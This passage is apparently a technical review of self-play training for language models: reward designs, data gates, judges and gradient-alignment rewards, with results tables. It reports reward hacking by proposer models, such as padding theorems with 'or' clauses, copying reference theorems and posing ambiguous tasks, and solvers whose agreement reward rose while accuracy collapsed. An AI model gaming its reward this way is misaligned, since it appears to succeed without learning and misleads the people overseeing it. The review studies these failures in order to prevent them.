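A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules, removes most of this uncertainty. In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover), Dong and Ma (2025) use a language model both to prove theorems and to conjecture new ones. They wanted to prevent a common problem in training on a fixed collection of theorems, where the prover stops improving because it finds too few correct proofs to learn from.

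The prover tries both the original theorems and the new conjectures, and trains on the proofs it finds. In later descriptions of the method, *Bourbaki* (2025) says the conjecturer aims for conjectures just beyond the prover's current ability, while *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) calls them barely provable. The second description fits the method better, because the prover gets no proof to train on from a conjecture it never proves.

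A checked proof is correct however weak the prover is, so one success in many attempts establishes a theorem. A failure shows much less, since the conjecture may be false or just too hard for the prover. The checker also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

### Rewarding structure

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer mainly for how a problem is built. Its system, OPT-Zero, learns optimisation modelling, turning a practical problem into formulas that standard software can solve. For example, a bakery earns 3 euros on a loaf and 5 on a cake, and can sell at most 4 loaves and 6 cakes. Each loaf needs one hour in the oven and each cake needs two, with 10 hours available. For x loaves and y cakes, the software maximises 3x + 5y within these limits and finds that 4 loaves and 3 cakes earn the most, 27 euros.

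One language model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes a description in words, the formulas, and code to solve them. As solver, it sees only the description and has to produce its own formulas and code. An optimisation program such as Gurobi solves the proposer's formulas to get the right answer. The proposer's reward is

validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if the formulas have an optimal solution and 0 if they don't. Correctness is 1 if the proposer's own code finds that solution, and a smaller fixed value otherwise. The correctness term resembles the requirement that Alice carry out her own task, though the proposer still gets some reward when its code fails.

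The structure score ranges from a small minimum to 1. It depends on how many variables and constraints affect the solution, and on how closely the constraints tie the variables together. Because oven time is limited, the bakery has to trade loaves against cakes. Without that limit, it would make as much of each product as it could sell, and the problem would score lower for connected constraints.

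Solve rates still have an indirect effect, because the solver attempts the new problems after each round and the system bases its next structural target on those of medium difficulty. Jiang, Wu and colleagues report that the structural reward worked better than one based on solve rates, and that OPT-Zero matched methods trained on between 10,000 and 200,000 annotated problems.

The software checks the formulas, but not whether the description matches them. If the proposer forgot to mention the oven time, the formulas would still give 27 euros, but the solver could not find that answer. The structural score is also specific to this kind of problem. Someone would have to design another one for geometry or web searches, just as CoDE's designers had to decide what made a website difficult.

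### Descendants and look-alikes

Of these systems, eva draws most clearly on earlier work. Ye and colleagues present it as a revival of asymmetric self-play, describe Alice and Bob, and cite PAIRED and ACCEL for their use of regret. Zhao and colleagues cite Alice and Bob when explaining Absolute Zero's reward, and list POET, PAIRED and Goal GAN among earlier systems that invent tasks. Both eva and Absolute Zero use the solver's own best attempt as the standard, as PLR's maximum Monte Carlo score does, and neither has an antagonist.

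In discussing earlier work, R-Zero and OPT-Zero concentrate on self-play for language models, including Absolute Zero, so their link to Alice and Bob is indirect. Dong and Ma say that STP was inspired by mathematicians, who often make progress by posing variations on known results. STP's resemblance to the older curricula may come more from addressing the same problem than from borrowing their solution.

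### Search, tools and the value of a problem

Several systems extend these designs to models that look things up or call other software. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions with answers for a solver that uses a search engine, and some of the questions require several linked searches. Simple questions earn the proposer less as the solver improves. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains a generator to write requests together with the correct call to a software tool. The generator's reward adds a score for the request's difficulty to a score for whether the request makes sense. The system then keeps only the requests where the solver's answers consistently match the generator's, and orders them from easy to hard.

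A medium solve rate doesn't guarantee that a problem teaches the right skill. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward because a question about an image may confuse the solver without requiring any of the tools it is supposed to learn.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tests a more general remedy on Absolute Zero's programming tasks. It rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the solver's loss on the task and the gradient on those problems. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Only tasks with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 qualify.

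The next table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter code model. The last two rows show the mean and standard deviation of three runs, and the solver-only row comes from a single run:

| Proposer's reward | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver trains) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

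Absolute Zero's reward helped a little with programming but not with mathematics, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that training the proposer contributed only a small part of the gain. Gradient alignment did better on both, though the mathematics scores varied so much between runs that the size of its advantage there is uncertain. Someone also has to choose the 32 problems and supply their solutions, so the method, unlike Absolute Zero, needs outside data. When the researchers applied it to theorem proving, they instead used a theorem from the proposer's prompt as the reference, and the proposer learned to produce near-copies of that theorem.

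## Why does language-model self-play collapse or stall?

Self-play often improves a language model for a few rounds, then stops helping or makes the model worse. The near-copies that CompassPlay's proposer learned to write are one example of this problem. Three invented tasks show how it can happen.

Suppose the proposer writes a Python program that puts the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set and returns them as a list. A set has no fixed order, so Python may list the words differently each time the program runs. If the solver guesses among the six possible orders, it matches the recorded answer about one time in six. Absolute Zero's reward, 1 − s, would then be 0.83, the same as for a sound problem of equal difficulty, but the solver has nothing to learn from it. (Absolute Zero runs every program twice to catch tasks like this.)

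Labelling by vote, as R-Zero does, can also reinforce the solver's own mistakes. In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, so −7 // 2 is −4. If a solver usually rounds towards zero and answers −3, the vote would label −3 as correct, and training would make that answer more common.

Practice can be useless even when the task is sound and the answer is correct. For example, a proposer might pose the theorem that, for every whole number n, either n³ + 5n is divisible by 6, or n is prime, or n² is less than n. Proving any one part for every n proves the theorem, but only the first part is always true. Having to find that part makes the theorem harder than the first claim alone, but teaches the prover no extra mathematics.

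### Checking tasks or checking answers

Pu and colleagues investigated where a reliable check matters most. They separated the data gate, which decides which tasks enter training, from the reward for attempting those tasks. In their main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters played both roles, as in Absolute Zero, writing Python programs and predicting their outputs. With the gate on, a task entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response the system could parse entered training.

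A grounded solver was rewarded for matching Python's output. An intrinsic solver gave sixteen answers, and the reward for each was the fraction of the sixteen that agreed with it, so ten matching answers each received 10/16, whether or not they were correct. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed more often. Failure meant not matching Python's output if the proposer was grounded, or the proposer's own claimed output if it was intrinsic.

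Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. Before self-play, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations:

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
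| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned Python in every combination when the gate was on, and rewarding agreement instead of correctness lowered its score by only 0.04. Scores fell almost to zero in all combinations when the gate was off. The same pattern appeared in separate tests of predicting a program's input and writing code.

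The ungated intrinsic solvers failed in the same way as the one that answered −3. Within about 200 steps, their answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Their reward rose as they got worse, much as PAIRED's adversary could raise its reward without either solver improving. Pu and colleagues found that the solver could reach agreement most easily on ambiguous tasks, so bad tasks could earn high reward and do harm.

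The ungated grounded solvers failed for a different reason. Their training filled up with programs whose output depended on things like the order of a set or how decimals were displayed, so there was no stable answer to match. This can't happen in the small language, where the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. Each score in the small language comes from only 150 test problems, so the gains from 0.53 to about 0.6 are weak evidence of learning, but the fall to 0.18 is much too large to be chance.

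These results suggest that a reliable check is needed most when tasks enter training. Once every task had a definite answer, even a vote was good enough to learn from. But this check works by running the program, which also produces the right answer, so it could also be used to grade the solver. R-Zero has no similar check for its mathematics questions.

Checking only the proposer's work may do harm. In Python with the gate off, an intrinsic solver collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer's cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. Results in the small language don't clearly support the paradox, since the solver with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the one with the intrinsic proposer ended at 0.18.

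### How much can leak through?

With both roles intrinsic, Pu and colleagues also tried a leaky gate, which let in each invalid task with a fixed probability. At a leak of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but only 0.004 at 40 per cent. This collapse did not show in an average over several kinds of test, which at 40 per cent was 0.329, slightly above its starting value.

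In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. The same leak had barely lowered accuracy when it was there from the start, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

A strict gate prevented collapse but not stalling. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised on stored tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. By then, less than 1 per cent of the proposer's output was entering training. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

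Systems that label by agreement tend to deteriorate more gradually. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* describes eight rounds of training on questions about images, using only those on which the proposer and solver agreed. A separate judge put the accuracy of the training data at 68.5 per cent in the first round, 58.7 in the fifth and 43.6 in the eighth. Test scores peaked around the fifth or sixth round and then fell. But less accurate labels don't always mean a worse solver, because harder questions produce more mistakes. In *VisPlay* (2025), the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72 to 61 per cent while the solver's score on the first round's questions rose from 44 to 49.

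### A judge for useful theorems

Because a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, Bailey and colleagues added a judge in Self-Guided Self-Play, or SGS. The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems in the formal language Lean. For each target that the solver hasn't proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem and earns

(1 − s) × guide score

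The first factor drops to zero for theorems that the solver never proves or finds too easy. The guide is a frozen copy of the original model, with a little extra training to make it format its scores properly. It rates the new theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 1 if it has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The guide score is

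relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

unless complexity is 3 or 4, in which case the score is 0. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 6. One that joins several unrelated claims with "or" scores 0, however relevant it is.

Without the guide, the proposer did learn to write such theorems. More than 80 per cent of its conclusions eventually contained "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets' conclusions, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets'. The solver had more provable theorems to practise on, but it proved fewer targets.

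The guide had a modest effect. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually prove, and got 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unproved targets seems to have mattered more. When the proposer didn't see the targets and there was no guide, self-play did no better than training on the targets alone. A frozen proposer that saw the targets did better, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote.

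The solver can also leave the proposer without rewards. With one common learning rule, the solver's entropy collapsed, and it ended up proving most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar loss of entropy in Absolute Zero, though entropy fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen.

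### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* adapts SGS's training code and uses its 3,323 theorems, but replaces the judge with the gradient comparison from the previous section. A solver might succeed half the time both at counting letters in a scrambled string and at finding a remainder. A reward for difficulty would treat these tasks alike, although finding a remainder is probably better practice for improving at mathematics.

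CompassPlay estimates this from gradients. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient on reference problems with known solutions. A small training step of size η on the new task changes the weights θ to θ − ηg. This lowers the loss on the reference problems by about

η × (g · g_ref)

This product also rises with the size of g, even if the direction is no better. Suppose there are only two weights and g_ref is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a product of 3, while one with gradient (1, 0) has a product of 1, even though its gradient points in the same direction as g_ref. CompassPlay therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.6 for the first task and 1 for the second. In single runs, rewarding the cosine instead of the product improved results by 2.3 points in programming and 3.0 in mathematics.

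CompassPlay's gains over Absolute Zero's reward in the previous section came after equal numbers of training steps. Calculating the gradients makes each step slower, so 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. At equal cost, the advantage is smaller:

| GPU-hours | Programming, CompassPlay | Programming, Absolute Zero's reward | Mathematics, CompassPlay | Mathematics, Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
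| 40 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| 60 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| 69 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

CompassPlay's lead appears only late in training, and it isn't clear whether another 24 GPU-hours would have let the other method catch up. A more direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on each group of new tasks and measure how much it improves. When the researchers reimplemented SOAR, which does this, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and the results were worse, though they ran it only once.

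In the Lean experiments, the proposer's prompt contained a theorem, and the solver's own proof of that theorem served as the reference. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible new theorems were close copies of the one in the prompt. In an earlier round that the researchers checked in detail, 77.5 per cent differed from the original only in names and spacing. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the two theorems, and the share of copies fell below 0.5 per cent.

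With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many targets in 93 rounds as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. But after 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each result comes from one run, and when progress is this slow, a lead of 21 theorems can look like a large saving in time.

### Does the reference bring back human guidance?

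In the programming experiments, it does. The solver never trains on the 32 solved mathematics problems, but they determine which tasks the proposer learns to write. They come from the same collection of competition problems as one of the mathematics tests, although none appears in that test. The gain in mathematics is therefore less surprising than if the proposer had received no guidance about the subject. Still, 32 problems are far fewer than the tens of thousands used in ordinary training.

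In Lean, the solver writes the reference proofs, but most of the original theorems come from problems that people wrote. SGS depends on those theorems as targets and on a guide that reflects human judgement. Bailey and colleagues inspected theorems from a long trial run and instructed the guide to penalize the flaws they found. They expect that harder problems will require a guide that learns for itself what makes a theorem useful. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses human input more explicitly, by including a few human-written examples in the proposer's prompt.

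A reference doesn't have to come from people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two untrained networks. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict the bytes that the programs output. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but adding random bytes makes any output harder to predict and teaches the learner nothing. They instead based the reward on how the gradient on new output compares with the overall change in the learner's weights during the second half of training so far. Random bytes shouldn't push the weights in any consistent direction, so they should earn little.

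The learner got steadily better at predicting text, images and audio that it had never trained on, and improved much faster than a learner trained on randomly drawn programs. Cowsik and colleagues used text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings, so human data still had some influence. Predicting bytes is also very different from solving mathematical problems, so this result doesn't show that CompassPlay could work without its 32 examples.

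### How long do the gains last?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
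| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By round 15, the solver had become less consistent, and it also failed every attempt at many problems that it could once solve. Its solutions to the rest were less varied. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined under all six methods in the study. The comparison methods included Absolute Zero, which suggests that checking answers with Python doesn't prevent a decline.

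Wang and colleagues also looked for an early warning. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. If it predicted both equally well, the next round added little new. In all six methods, this warning appeared one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training when it appeared raised the average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 per cent.

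The number of rounds before a decline varies even for the same method. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero peaked in the second round, while the paper's own system improved for all ten rounds tested. That system trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, using pairs of answers where one should be better, such as the solver's answer and the proposer's own attempt at the same question. When the judge was frozen, scores levelled off after about three rounds. However, the judge started as an existing reward model, and ten rounds were a fairly short run because the solver trained for only 15 steps in each.

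The table compares how long different systems improved. A round means a different amount of training in each.

| System | Rounds with gains | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, in reruns by Chu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | 2 and 4 | Scores fell |
| *G-Zero* (2026) | 2 | Answers became so short that the filter rejected all 1,994 training pairs |
| *Dr. Zero*, larger model | 2 | Score fell slightly, from 0.372 to 0.360 |
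| *R-Diverse* (2026) | 5 | Reported results end |
| *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* | About 5 or 6 | Scores fell |
| J-Zero | 10 | Run ended |
| SGS | 200 | Run ended |

R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording, but differently worded questions can still require the same few patterns of reasoning. R-Diverse tries to prevent this repetition.

SGS has by far the longest record of improvement, but its main measure counts every target the solver has ever proved, so the total can't fall. The solver's success rate on the targets in each round also rose steadily, which is better evidence that it kept learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each. But the 7-billion-parameter model had about 1,600 attempts at each target during training, so the comparison doesn't show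 that the smaller model is the better prover.

SGS also provides the closest comparison with curated data at equal computation. Bailey and colleagues tested it against training on the 3,323 targets alone, measuring computation by the number of texts each method generated. SGS proved more throughout, and its estimated eventual total was 7 per cent higher. This shows that self-made problems can add to a curated set, but doesn't show whether they can replace one.

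Jiang and colleagues trained OPT-Zero for 15 rounds without curated problems, and it solved 90.3 per cent of the test problems. The best model trained on curated data solved 90.4 per cent, and it led by 83.9 to 81.6 per cent when each of the six tests counted equally. Jiang and colleagues didn't equalize the computation used by the methods. When they added some curated problems to OPT-Zero's training, it solved 91.3 per cent.
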